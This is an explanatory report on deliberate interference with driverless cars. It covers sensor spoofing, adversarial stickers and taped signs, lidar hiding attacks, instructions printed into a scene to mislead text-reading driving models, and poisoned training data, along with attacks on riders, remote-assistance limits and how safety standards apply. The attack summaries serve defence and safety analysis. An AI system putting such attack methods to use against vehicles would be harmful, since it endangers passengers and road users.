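The closest thing to a public test on a robotaxi was informal. CarExpert's *How a T-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks* describes videos in which a man named Carr wore a stop-sign T-shirt in front of Waymo's Jaguars. The car stopped, and drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt. Some viewers objected that it had stopped only because a pedestrian was in the road, so he tried again from the pavement. The robotaxis stopped in three of four further attempts.

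Four attempts on public streets are too few to give a reliable rate. The videos also date from when Waymo's former rival Cruise had suspended its service, and Waymo has changed its software since. Still, the result fits the pattern in the other experiments. An ordinary picture of a stop sign made a driverless car stop unnecessarily, with no need for a subtle adversarial sticker. This error is much less dangerous than driving through a real stop sign, and the videos give no evidence that anyone could make a Waymo do that.

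Tests of driver-assistance systems can't replace tests of robotaxis. The four cars in the NDSS test read signs mainly with a front camera, and their drivers could overrule them. A robotaxi has more sensors and a detailed map, but nobody on board to notice a mistake. Neither a low success rate against a family car nor a crash by a research vehicle therefore proves how a robotaxi would respond to the same attack. Operators have the cars and the test tracks, so they could run these experiments themselves and put the results in their safety cases.

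### Which defences have worked

**Sensor redundancy**, the defence most often cited on behalf of robotaxis, should defeat many attacks that work on one sensor. A camera can still see a pedestrian whom a laser hides from the lidar, and a projected pedestrian has no depth for a lidar to measure. But UC Irvine researchers report that they 3D-printed a rock-shaped object that neither the lidar nor the camera of a test car identified, although both identified an ordinary box. The defences they tried reduced the attack's success rate only to 66%.

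A car with redundant sensors also needs a rule for when they disagree. If it brakes whenever any sensor detects an obstacle, hiding a real obstacle from it is hard, but stopping it with a fake one is easy. If it waits for two sensors to agree, a fake wall on the lidar won't stop it, but an attacker who hides a pedestrian from one sensor may keep it from braking. Redundancy helps little when an attacker changes what a sign appears to say, because only the cameras can read it.

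Sato and colleagues call the combination of different sensors "far from being sufficient as a defense". By contrast, the survey *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, describes the industry's ways of detecting and limiting attacks on lidar and radar as relatively mature. The pedestrian experiment gives some reason to doubt that, at least for lidar, but it didn't include a car that also uses cameras, so it doesn't settle the question for such cars.

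Changes to the lidar itself have stopped some older attacks. Many recent lidars randomly vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats attacks that create false objects by predicting the next pulse. Some also mark their pulses so that they can recognise them. In Sato and colleagues' tests, marking limited an older attack to removing at most about 20% of the points in the target area, but a new attack that allowed for the marking removed at least 96%. Manufacturers added both features to keep lidars from interfering with one another, not to resist attackers. Stronger marking would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

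**Consistency checks** compare what a sensor reports now with what it reported earlier, or with what another instrument implies. The sign memory in the commercial cars is one example, and it appears to have helped stop most of the hiding attacks. It would not stop a fake sign, because the car would remember that too. Nagata and colleagues check the lidar's position estimate against the car's motion sensors, which a laser can't affect. This check detected the attacks on positioning, including their own new one, and reduced the resulting drift.

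Software that tracks objects over time can even help an attacker. Zhang and colleagues explain that a false object within five metres of a modern lidar would make the car brake at once, but is hard to create. A false object farther away is easier to create, and if it seems to be moving, the car's software may track it, predict a collision and brake hard.

**Map priors**, such as the recorded position of each stop sign, should still work when someone hides or removes the sign, but none of the sign experiments measured how well. Maps offer less protection against added signs. Road crews put up temporary stop signs, so a car can't safely ignore every one that is missing from its map. Waymo's cars stopped for the T-shirt despite their maps. Maps can't help with a hidden pedestrian.

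**Robust training** exposes the software to attacks while it learns. Curran and colleagues report that this makes systems considerably stronger against known attacks but slightly worse in normal conditions. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test in which researchers stuck printed strips on a real 35 mph sign, photographed it from four distances and gave each photograph to four models. The models read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases before robust training and in 12 of 16 after it.

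The improvement is real, but the test was very small. The farthest photograph was taken from 4.6 metres, which a car at 35 mph covers in about 0.3 seconds, and the researchers left testing against attackers who adapt to the trained model for future work. *Off the Rails* shows why adaptation matters, because the model trained with altered images resisted the printed patch best but remained highly vulnerable when the attacker changed the pixels directly.

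Defences have been tested least on models that read text. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that simple rules for cleaning up the command text helped substantially. Such rules can correct a misspelling, but a printed sign that says "proceed" has no misspelling to correct. Burbano and colleagues suggest using filters to detect instructions in the scene and training models to ignore those instructions, but leave both for later work.

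Curran and colleagues conclude that nobody has a provable defence against attacks on perception, and that researchers often add defences to their papers as an afterthought. A manufacturer can still use imperfect defences in a safety case if it states which attacks they stopped, rather than just claiming that the car "has redundant sensors".

### Harm outside the laboratory

The evidence on sensor deception comes from researchers, apart from one case involving a man in a T-shirt. It includes no confirmed case of someone using sensor deception to hurt people on a public road. That may be because people who want to interfere with robotaxis have simpler means, such as cones. Sato and colleagues call their laser equipment costly, but they see no major technical obstacle to using it on a public road, and suggest that someone might do so to damage the reputation of driverless services.

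The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence that none has happened than it would be for rock throwing, because a successful deception could pass for an ordinary software error. A crash report would look much the same whether a car missed a pedestrian on its own or because somebody pointed a laser at it. The car's own recordings may show the difference, since the attacks that hid the pedestrian leave a distinctive random scatter of points in the lidar data. Sato and colleagues think software could detect this scatter, and an operator could search for it after every unexplained crash or hard stop.

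## Whether stopping is a safe response

The false lidar wall and the stop-sign T-shirt both made a vehicle stop, which would be a safe result under most safety arguments. A stationary car can't run anyone over, and it can stay where it is until the problem clears or help arrives. This reasoning depends on the car doing little harm where it stands and on its passengers being safe while they wait.

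A stopped car can do harm even in ordinary traffic. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) disputes that stopping is always a safe fallback, citing robotaxis that repeatedly stopped in San Francisco's traffic lanes in 2023, in front of buses and trams, and a food delivery vehicle that got in the way of a fire engine in 2025. People who interfere on purpose add to the danger because they choose where the car stops and often stay beside it.

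### From cones to fires

In July 2023, in the days before a state vote on letting Waymo and Cruise expand, Safe Street Rebel used traffic cones to stop driverless cars. Mission Local (2023) went out with the group on a night when it stopped three cars. The group stopped about ten on its best night that week. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023) reports that a disabled car flashed orange lights and stayed put until someone removed the cone. Remote staff can't remove a cone, so the companies sent crews, who could arrive in as little as ten minutes, according to the activists.

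The activists tried to limit the harm by avoiding bus stops and the middle of junctions and by looking for empty cars, although dark windows once misled them and a woman inside a Waymo swore at them. Later attackers took less care. On 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, about a dozen people smashed the windows of a Waymo, sprayed it with paint and threw a firework inside. Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco* reports that the incident began just before 9 p.m. and that the car was already on fire when firefighters arrived at 9:03. The car was empty and nobody was hurt.

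Another empty Waymo stopped at a red light in Los Angeles around 4 a.m. one day in January 2025. A group surrounded it, tore off a door and shattered the glass, and police made no arrests (Los Angeles Times, *Group vandalizes Waymo robotaxi in Los Angeles’ Beverly Grove neighborhood, police say*). During protests there in June 2025, vandals damaged at least six Waymos and burned some completely. Waymo said passengers had got out before the vandalism began (Mathews 2025, *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*). The company then withdrew its cars from downtown but kept running elsewhere in the city.

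Nobody was hurt in these incidents largely because the cars were empty. That was partly luck, because Waymo's cars in California drive empty for only about half their miles. The Chinatown car was burning within minutes, and a passenger would have had to choose between staying in it and stepping out into the crowd.

A car that attackers have stopped can also harm uninvolved people. In July 2026 a man climbed onto a Waymo in East Hollywood and pulled out parts of it, and traffic on Sunset Boulevard stopped until police removed him, according to International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo*. Such a delay matters more when it holds up an ambulance. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance on a street near a shooting that March. Nobody had interfered with that car, but a person standing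 in front of it could have caused the same blockage.

### Riders shut in

In January 2026, a man crossed in front of a Waymo taking Doug Fulop and two other passengers home through San Francisco, then turned back and began screaming. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The attack lasted about six minutes, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

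The passengers called the police and Waymo. Waymo's support staff stayed on the phone but said they would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be all right with the doors locked. The software doesn't let a rider take the wheel. Bystanders eventually began cheering the man on, which distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to drive off. The police came shortly afterwards. The windows held, though Fulop thought the man would have broken through if he had kept hitting the same one.

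Sherman Watson, the passenger mentioned earlier in the argument over the mayor's demands, was attacked for ten minutes that May, and his windscreen did break. World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗*, which summarises a San Francisco Chronicle report, describes how the remote staff responded. Watson's car was at a traffic light on an empty road at about 3:30 a.m. on 9 May when a man took hold of the front bumper. A second man joined him, and the two took turns hitting the windscreen with a club-like object. A remote assistant noticed that the car wasn't moving and called the police, but could not tell Watson when they would come. Watson asked the staff to move the car, but they refused and said that it was blocked. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*, the glass may have cut Watson, and he later sought therapy.

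Waymo had described stronger defences than these. Los Angeles Times' *After man tries to drive off in a Waymo* (2025) reports Waymo's assurances that its cars can manoeuvre evasively, sound the horn and tell people outside that the car is calling 911, and that the outside door handles fold in during a ride. The locked doors worked in both San Francisco attacks, but the evasive manoeuvres did not get either car away, and Watson said he couldn't sound the horn. A safety case that lists such features would need to include when each one operates and how often it has ended an attack.

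The cameras also helped less than advocates of deployment might expect, because filming people who approach the car deters them only if someone uses the footage. Waymo refused to give Watson the video, and SFist reports that the police could not seek a warrant for it unless Waymo, whose car the men had damaged, wanted to press charges.

Some riders still prefer a car without a driver after similar incidents. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author and speaker, told the New York Times that five men on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles in May 2025, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They gave up after about five minutes. He said he felt safe because the cameras were recording, and because a human driver might have panicked, escalated the situation or made him hand over his wallet. Amina Green, whose Waymo two men blocked in San Francisco in 2024, said she had felt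 like "a sitting duck" but still thought Waymo was safer than ride-hailing drivers, some of whom had watched YouTube while driving. She told 404 Media, in *Men Harassed a Woman in a Driverless Waymo*, that the human factor would be harder to solve than anything else.

These riders have a reasonable point, since a locked car with strong glass is a decent place to wait out a robbery, and a driver who carries a wallet or loses his temper can sometimes make one worse. But their attackers gave up and left them unhurt, which makes it easier to think well of the car. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy.

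Riders' injuries so far have been slight, and the worst in the attacks described here is Watson's possible cut. In autumn 2024, Gazetteer SF found no reports of a robotaxi passenger being violently assaulted or robbed, though its article *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* described a man waving a knife at a rider through the window. Locked doors have therefore been enough against fists for six minutes and against clubs for about ten, but this is little evidence that they would be enough against a crowd with fireworks.

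### The Denver trappings

The man who threw eggs at Waymos in Denver has injured nobody. Jeff Hunley, who was riding in one of the cars, said he was "more shocked than scared" and felt safe inside, according to Attack of the Fanboy. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that the man sometimes drove away and left the cars boxed in by his cones.

The Denver case is more informative about the police and the courts, on which the safe stop also depends. Waymo reported seven of the roughly thirty incidents and asked for criminal charges. Philip Reinert, a deputy district attorney, replied that it was a civil matter because the office saw no damage and therefore no crime. Attack of the Fanboy puts Waymo's total cleaning bill so far at about $2,000, while Head Topics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones* gives about $800 for each incident and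 up to $2,000 with downtime and labour. Jason Dunn, a former US Attorney for Colorado, argued that such losses probably do amount to criminal mischief if prosecutors can prove that the man knowingly caused them.

After the case drew public attention, the district attorney's office began collecting evidence of damage and said it would work with the city attorney to stop the man. Officials were still looking into the case on 3 December, according to Stumpf. San Francisco's prosecutors had moved faster against Walker Reed Quinn, who was accused of climbing onto one Waymo and breaking another's windscreen. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) reports that prosecutors charged him with four counts of vandalism and asked to keep him in custody until trial.

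In both cities the argument was about damage to the car. At least at first, Reinert's office did not treat holding a car in place as an offence in itself, whether or not the car had a passenger. An operator whose safety case ends with "the car stops and the police come" therefore needs to know what the local police and prosecutors will do about a person who only stands in the car's way.

### Why the car can't simply drive on

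SFist asked whether the car in the January attack should have tried to get away from the man, even if it might have hit him or a pedestrian.

If the software never moves the car towards a person standing in front of it, anybody can keep the car stopped for as long as they are willing to stand there, at no risk to themselves. If the software will push past a person in some circumstances, it has to recognise those circumstances from sensor data on how far away the person is and how they are moving. A drunk man leaning on the bonnet, a child who has dropped a ball and a passer-by who has come to help the passenger can all look like an attacker for a few seconds, and a car that pushes on will sooner or later hit one of them.

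If cars pushed past anyone their software flagged as an attacker, the share of those people who were harmless would depend mostly on how rare attackers are. Suppose people step in front of a fleet's cars 100,000 times a day and five of them mean harm. If the software recognised all five and wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless people, the cars would push past about 105 people a day, about 100 of them harmless.

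Waiting improves these odds, since few harmless people spend three minutes hitting a car. But the passenger has to sit through the three minutes.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) examines how autonomous vehicles affect people who only want to cross the road. It treats the crossing as a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually yield to human drivers, even when they have right of way. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball explains that pedestrians have far more to lose from a collision and can't rule out that the driver is drunk or looking elsewhere.

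A simple version with invented numbers shows how this changes when the driver is a computer. A pedestrian should step out if the chance that the car fails to stop, multiplied by the harm of being hit, is less than the harm of waiting. If the wait is ten seconds, and being hit is as bad as waiting ten million seconds (about four months), the pedestrian should step out whenever the chance of being hit is below one in a million. The pedestrian should therefore wait if one human driver in 10,000 would fail to stop, but step out if only one robotaxi in ten million would.

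The better a car is at stopping for people, the less reason they have to give way to it. Millard-Ball compares the passenger's experience to driving down "a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children", a passage quoted in The Drive's *How pedestrians will destroy the autonomous car*. According to UC Santa Cruz's summary of his paper, pedestrians not giving way might have the benefit of helping to turn cities over to them, but it would slow the cars down and could put people off using them.

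His forecast is about a city dominated by driverless cars, and no such city exists yet. Someone who steps into the road today usually can't count on the next car being a robotaxi. His pedestrians also want to cross, so each delays a car by a few seconds and then leaves, whereas an attacker gains by staying. The model explains why blocking a car is safe for the person who does it, but it puts no limit on how long the car can be blocked.

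*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested an alternative to always yielding, using a real vehicle and human subjects. The vehicle sometimes does not yield, which creates a credible threat of either a very small risk of collision or a larger risk of coming uncomfortably close. The subjects behaved much as the model predicted, but as if a collision were only as bad as a surprisingly short delay. This suggests that they also wanted to keep their distance from the vehicle, apart from avoiding a collision.

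Threats from the vehicle could help with people who walk out in front of robotaxis because they can. They would probably do little against a man who is already punching one, because he doesn't want to keep his distance, and the experiment had to keep its subjects safe. If the threats are bluffs, a single video showing this could also end the vehicle's advantage.

The rules a manufacturer could adopt differ in what an attacker has to do and in who might get hurt.

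| When a person blocks the way, the car | To hold it, an attacker needs | Who may get hurt |
|---|---|---|
| stays still | to stand there | Passengers, and anyone who needs the road |
| leaves by any route that is clear of people | helpers or obstacles on the other sides | People or traffic that the sensors miss |
| creeps forward until the person steps aside | to stand firm or lie down | Someone who can't step aside |
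| drives on if software or staff judge it an attack | to look harmless | The attacker, and anyone mistaken for one |

Leaving by a clear route seems the best option to start with, because it avoids most of the dilemma. The road around Watson's car was empty when the first man grabbed the front bumper, so a human driver might have reversed away from him before the second man arrived. The car can't leave this way once a crowd has surrounded it.

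Creeping forward, as human drivers often do, is more dangerous than it looks. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suspended its driverless service, and its chief executive resigned in November. After this, manufacturers will be reluctant to let their cars move while a person is touching them. Ziwen Wan, who studied open-source driving software at the University of California, Irvine, told KQED that cars freeze at harmless objects for the same reason, because their programmers fear a collision more than a needless stop.

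Traffic cones are an easier problem because nobody gets hurt if a car nudges one. The danger is what the cone may be guarding, such as a trench or a road worker. In Denver, once the man had left, a remote assistant could check through the cameras whether anything was behind his cones and guide the car out. If cars stayed boxed in for long after that, the cause was slow help or a rule against passing cones, and a company can change either without risking injury to anyone.

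### What remote staff can do

Gazetteer SF describes three kinds of help for a Waymo passenger. Support staff talk to riders and can contact the police. Remote operators can send a stuck car simple prompts, such as guidance past a broken traffic light, but according to Koopman, Waymo has maintained that they can't drive it. Waymo can also send someone to drive the car away. None of these deals well with an attacker, because support staff can't control the car, the operators' prompts leave the ADS to decide whether the way is clear, and a driver who arrives on foot has to get past the attacker.

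Koopman doubts that letting call-centre staff drive the cars would solve this, because working out what is happening would probably take longer than the passenger has. He thinks a small team of highly trained crisis specialists with full control might do better, though the industry has not settled who would be responsible for their actions. He says a human driver is "the captain of the ship" and deals with anything that happens on board, a job nobody has taken over in a driverless car.

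His point about time is strong for an attack with a knife or a gun, but weaker for the two San Francisco attacks, which lasted six and ten minutes. That is long enough for someone to check the camera feeds, see which side of the car is clear and wait for the attacker to step back. In January the staff were on the phone throughout, but Waymo's policy of not moving the car with a person nearby kept it there. A trained remote driver working under a different policy might have got Fulop away sooner. Intruders would want the same control because it would let them drive the cars, so a company that added it would have to protect it at least as carefully as the brakes.

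### Many cars at once

A remote team that can cope with one attacked car may not cope with fifty. Nobody has yet attacked a fleet on that scale, but two accidents in San Francisco created somewhat similar conditions.

In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic signals across much of the city, and Waymo's cars blocked junctions. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before going. It said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in a short time that a backlog built up and some cars stood in the road until staff replied.

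A backlog like that can grow suddenly. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 cars and fifteen remote assistants, who each take half a minute to answer a request. On a normal day each car needs help every two hours, and the assistants are busy less than a third of the time. Then the power fails, and each car needs a confirmation after every ten minutes of driving. The assistants can answer 30 requests a minute, so they need about 33 minutes to get through the whole fleet. Each car therefore drives for ten minutes and then waits for 23. At any moment about 700 cars are stationary, though none of them has a fault. Keeping them all moving would take about fifty assistants.

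On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, after fireworks at the bridge drew a crowd. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of power and needed towing, that one with passengers on board drove over a lit firework, and that another, according to Waymo, caught fire after driving over fireworks. Nobody reported an injury. Waymo said congestion had disrupted its operations and that its cars had served Super Bowl and World Cup games without such trouble. Mayor Lurie sent his letter to the state within two weeks.

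More remote assistants would have done little that night, since an assistant can't clear a road that is full of cars. Tow trucks and relief drivers have to come through the same traffic, and the stalled cars' batteries run down in the meantime. In 2023 Waymo and Cruise could rescue ten cars disabled with traffic cones in a night because the streets around them were open. A similar jam formed when Waymos stalled on flooded streets in San Francisco, where human drivers steered into deeper water to get around one of them, according to the AI Incident Database. Waymo paused its service across the Bay Area and resumed it the next morning.

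Attackers could do as much with fewer cars. A remote assistant can resolve a question about a dark traffic signal in seconds, but can't make someone let go of a bumper. If the company in the example had its assistants stay on the line with frightened passengers, a ten-minute attack would take as much of an assistant's time as twenty ordinary requests. Fifteen people, each holding an occupied car, would keep all fifteen assistants busy, and every other car that needed help would have to wait. Attackers can also choose the night of the fireworks, when the streets are already full.

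One protection is to make the cars depend less on confirmation. After waiting a minute for it at a dark signal, a car could pull over to the kerb and wait there without blocking anybody. For now, a stopped Waymo is at least on a city street, because the company took its cars off motorways nationwide after California barred them from its motorways in November 2026.

### What the UN rules leave open

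The United Kingdom raised some of these problems in two papers, both summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, for a UN working group that met in Sydney in October 2026. One lists open questions about the mitigated risk condition (the UN's name for the fallback condition), including how to define it, how to assess its risk, and what a manufacturer has to record and report once a car has entered it. According to the paper, a car may enter this condition after a collision or fault, when remote staff order the system switched off, when the car leaves its ODD, or when a human user fails to take over.

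A man holding a bumper causes none of these. The ADS is working, the car has hit nothing, and it is still on a street and at a speed it was designed for. On that reading, Watson's car never entered a fallback condition and was only giving way to a pedestrian for ten minutes, so any duty to record or report such conditions might not apply. A single risk assessment at the moment the car stopped would also have missed the attack, because the car was in little danger then and in much more once the second man arrived.

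The other paper sorts remote support into four categories. In remote termination, staff disable the automated driving until someone lifts the order. In remote fleet management, they only observe. In remote assistance, they give information while the automated driving system drives, and in remote driving, they drive the car from a distance. Waymo's operators, as Koopman describes them, provide remote assistance, and his crisis specialists would be remote drivers.

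The UK proposes that countries agree on the categories and definitions and add them to the rules without new requirements. Requirements might follow, including some for how an ADS must perform when the remote support it expects doesn't come. The cars at San Francisco's dark signals had this problem, and the rest of a fleet would have it too if attackers tied up its remote assistants. The group's plan for this second phase runs to 2028.

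The United States is not preparing a binding rule on whether stopping is a safe response. NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance in July 2026 and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. The proposed chapters include remote assistance and interactions with emergency services.

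## Which standards cover deliberate interference

The UN and NHTSA are still working on rules for stopped cars, but engineers have long had standards for analysing a car's dangers. Most of these deal with one kind of cause, such as broken electronics or hacking, and someone may interfere with a car without either. Suppose somebody puts strips of tape on a stop sign. People can still read it, but a robotaxi takes it for a speed limit sign, drives into the junction and injures someone in another car. Six standards and one UN regulation could have led the manufacturer to consider this beforehand.

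### Faults and design limits

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns systematic failures and random hardware failures (ISO, 2018). A programming mistake that has the same effect every time is a systematic failure, and a chip that burns out is a random one. In the junction crash, the camera, the chips and the program all worked as their makers intended, so the crash falls outside the standard.

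Misreading a taped sign could be classed as a systematic fault in the software. ISO (2022) accepts this about such weaknesses in the introduction to ISO 21448, but deals with them separately because they need different measures. ISO 26262 assumes that a car is safe as long as everything works as intended, but the manufacturer still has to show this for software that learned to recognise signs from examples.

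ISO 21448 covers the dangers that remain when nothing is broken, including software that can't perceive its surroundings correctly or copes badly with variations in sensor data. For example, the software might not recognize a stop sign half covered by snow or ivy. The taped sign exploits the same kind of weakness, so a manufacturer that tests its cars thoroughly on dirty and partly hidden signs might find the problem without considering vandalism.

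The standard is less clear about tape that somebody put there on purpose. The scope of ISO (2022) includes misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, but excludes cybersecurity threats and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use". ISO calls such actions feature abuse and seems to have had the system's users in mind, whereas the person who places the tape isn't using the car.

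The introduction also has a table showing which standard covers each cause of danger. It lists ISO 21448 for the effects of a vehicle's surroundings, including "passive infrastructure", and ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks that exploit security vulnerabilities, so a stop sign altered with tape fits both descriptions.

### Is tape on a sign a cyber threat?

ISO and the engineering association SAE International publish ISO/SAE 21434, a standard on cybersecurity engineering. Its definitions are broad enough to cover the tape. ISO/SAE (2021) define an attack as a set of deliberate actions that carries out a threat, with no mention of hacking, and a weakness as any "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour". An asset is anything of value, and integrity is one of the properties that engineers may need to protect.

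The standard applies to tape on a road sign if the engineers list the car's perception of the road as an asset, because the tape damages the integrity of that perception. If they list only computers, cables and data connections, they may never analyse the sign.

The standard applies only to electrical and electronic systems in the vehicle and excludes servers that communicate with the car. It can lead a manufacturer to change its software, but it gives no guidance to the road authority that maintains the sign. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, reported that the second edition would keep the same scope and still exclude external systems. Krzeszewski, who helps lead the working group, expected development to start in 2026 and take at least three years.

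UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) defines cyber security as the condition in which vehicles and their functions are protected from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Countries that apply the regulation refuse to approve a new type of vehicle that doesn't comply. The United States doesn't apply UN vehicle regulations, so Waymo's American cars don't need this approval.

The regulation defines "threat" as any potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, organisation or person, but it doesn't define "cyber threat". A manufacturer could argue that tape on a stop sign isn't a cyber threat because the tape touches no component of the car, the camera records the sign accurately, and nobody has altered any data. An approval authority could reply that the attack works only through the car's electronics, since a human driver would have stopped.

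A UNECE annex lists threats that every manufacturer has to consider, and a few come close to covering a road sign altered with tape. "Accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source" describes such a sign well, but UNECE puts it under communication channels and requires the vehicle to verify that messages are authentic, which it can't do with a metal sign. The annex also lists interference with sensors, but that fits a laser aimed at a lidar better than tape on a sign.

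The closest match is manipulation of the information that a sensor collects. UNECE's example is a magnet used to tamper with a gearbox sensor. The magnet changes what the sensor measures without breaking into the car's software, just as the tape changes what the camera sees. The remedy is again a poor fit, because UNECE prescribes measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access, but anyone can walk up to a stop sign.

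The regulation probably covers the tape, because it covers the magnet, which works in much the same way. The manufacturer must also perform an "exhaustive" risk assessment that covers the listed threats and any other relevant risk, so it can't leave out the tape merely because the annex doesn't mention signs.

Manufacturers must report new cyber-attacks to the authority at least once a year, but one that doesn't count taped signs as cyber-attacks would have no duty to report them under this rule. Authorities test cars mainly to check that the manufacturer has put its documented measures in place, so they may not test for an attack that its documents leave out. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, considers it important that test procedures cover the threats that AI introduces.

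### Machine learning, automated driving and the safety case

ISO/PAS 8800 deals with machine learning in road vehicles. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) compared how nine standards and laws treat five weaknesses of neural networks, the kind of software that recognises signs. They consider ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guide to the risks of machine learning. It directly addresses lack of robustness, their term for software performing worse when somebody or something disturbs its input, and recommends robustness tests, redundancy and more varied training data. It therefore covers the taped sign, which is a typical example of this weakness.

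ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. A car that runs a stop sign has failed at the driving task the document covers, whether the cause was tape on the sign, snow or a software bug.

UL 4600 sets out what a safety case must address. According to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the standard requires a security plan but leaves the details of information security out of scope. It does cover foreseeable abuse and physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor. GlobalSpec, an engineering catalogue, lists "accidental and malicious physical acts" by pedestrians and other road users among the standard's topics. UL 4600 therefore covers the tape, whether or not it counts as a cyber threat.

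Several of these documents will soon change, according to *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*, a list kept by the British standards body BSI.

| Document | Edition in December 2026 | Does it cover the taped sign? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second (2018); drafts of a third in public comment since October 2026 | No, because nothing has failed |
| ISO 21448 | First (2022); ISO plans a revision | Yes for the misreading, unless the tape counts as a cyber threat |
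| ISO/SAE 21434 | First (2021); second due in 2029 or later | Yes, if engineers treat what the car perceives as an asset |
| UN Regulation 155 | Original version, with amendments up to January 2025 | Probably, but a manufacturer could dispute it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First (2024); a full standard in two parts proposed | Yes, as a lack of robustness |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First (2025); work on a revision starts in February 2027 | Yes, as a failure of the driving system |
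| UL 4600 | Third (2023) | Yes, as a malicious physical act |

A manufacturer that follows all of these documents will almost certainly have to consider the taped sign somewhere. But the documents lead to two kinds of analysis, which can support different conclusions about how much the sign matters.

### Hazard analysis

ISO 26262 contains the car industry's standard method of hazard analysis. Engineers define the system, work out how it could misbehave, and combine each kind of misbehaviour with a driving situation to identify a hazardous event. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that fail on a winding country road in the dark.

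Engineers then rate the event on three scales. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, which includes deaths. Exposure describes how often cars are in the situation, and its highest class is E4. Controllability describes whether the people involved can still avoid harm, and C3 means they usually can't. Together the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous engineering. Engineers mark events below A "QM" because they need only ordinary quality management. Finally, they set a safety goal, such as "the car shall not enter a junction against a stop sign".

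Strictly, this rating method doesn't apply to the taped sign, because nothing has failed, but engineers can use it for other causes. A collision at a junction can kill, so its severity is S3. A robotaxi has no driver who could brake, so controllability is C3. Cars meet stop signs on nearly every trip, so exposure is E4. Together, these ratings give ASIL D, the highest level.

Another engineer might describe the situation as "approaching a stop sign that somebody has altered". Few cars ever do that, so exposure drops to E1 and the result is ASIL A, the lowest level. The crash is the same under both descriptions. The method works better with the wider one, because exposure is meant to rate driving situations and the tape is a cause of the misreading.

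A low rating can also be misleading for software that has learned its task. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses a driver-assistance example to show that even an AI component rated QM can create the kinds of danger that ISO 21448 covers.

### Threat analysis

Threat analysis, the method in ISO/SAE 21434, starts from what an attacker could damage. For the taped sign, the asset is the list of objects and signs that the car's software has recognised, and the property to protect is the list's integrity.

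The engineers then describe the damage. ISO/SAE count any adverse consequence that involves the vehicle and affects a road user, so a passenger trapped but unhurt for ten minutes would count here but not under ISO 26262. The engineers rate the impact, which is severe for a crash at a junction. Next they describe the threat and the steps an attacker has to take. In this case the attacker must find a pattern that this car's software misreads, make it, put it on the sign and leave before anyone intervenes.

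For each set of steps, the engineers rate attack feasibility, which is how easily an attacker could carry out those steps given the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge required. They combine feasibility with impact to get a risk level, then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. A manufacturer that accepts a risk can record its reasons in a cybersecurity claim. It also has to show, in a structured argument called a cybersecurity case, that the risks are not unreasonable.

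The feasibility rating of a tape attack depends on which attacker the engineers assume. A teenager with a roll of tape would almost certainly fail, since even published attacks mostly failed on commercial cars. A research team that owns one of the cars might succeed after months of work. If that team published its pattern, the teenager could print it, and the rating would rise from low to high without any change to the car.

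The industry generally treats hazard analysis and threat analysis as separate methods. Guidance from the German car industry's association (VDA, 2025) covers fifteen methods, with separate chapters for hazard analysis, threat analysis and the approach in ISO 21448.

### Both analyses on one neural network

Pavlitska and colleagues applied both methods to software that interprets camera images for a car that drives itself at least part of the time. They described the system once, then analyzed hazards and threats in parallel for each of the five weaknesses. For lack of robustness, the hazard was that a deliberately crafted input makes the software misclassify what it sees, and the car crashes or misses an object. They rated controllability C3 because a car designed to drive without a human has no driver to take over. They also identified three threats.

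| Threat from lack of robustness | Feasibility | Risk | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone places a crafted object in the scene | Medium, because it needs physical access | High | Robust training, detection of attacks |
| Someone slips manipulated images into the training data | High, because it is easy | High | Monitoring the training data |
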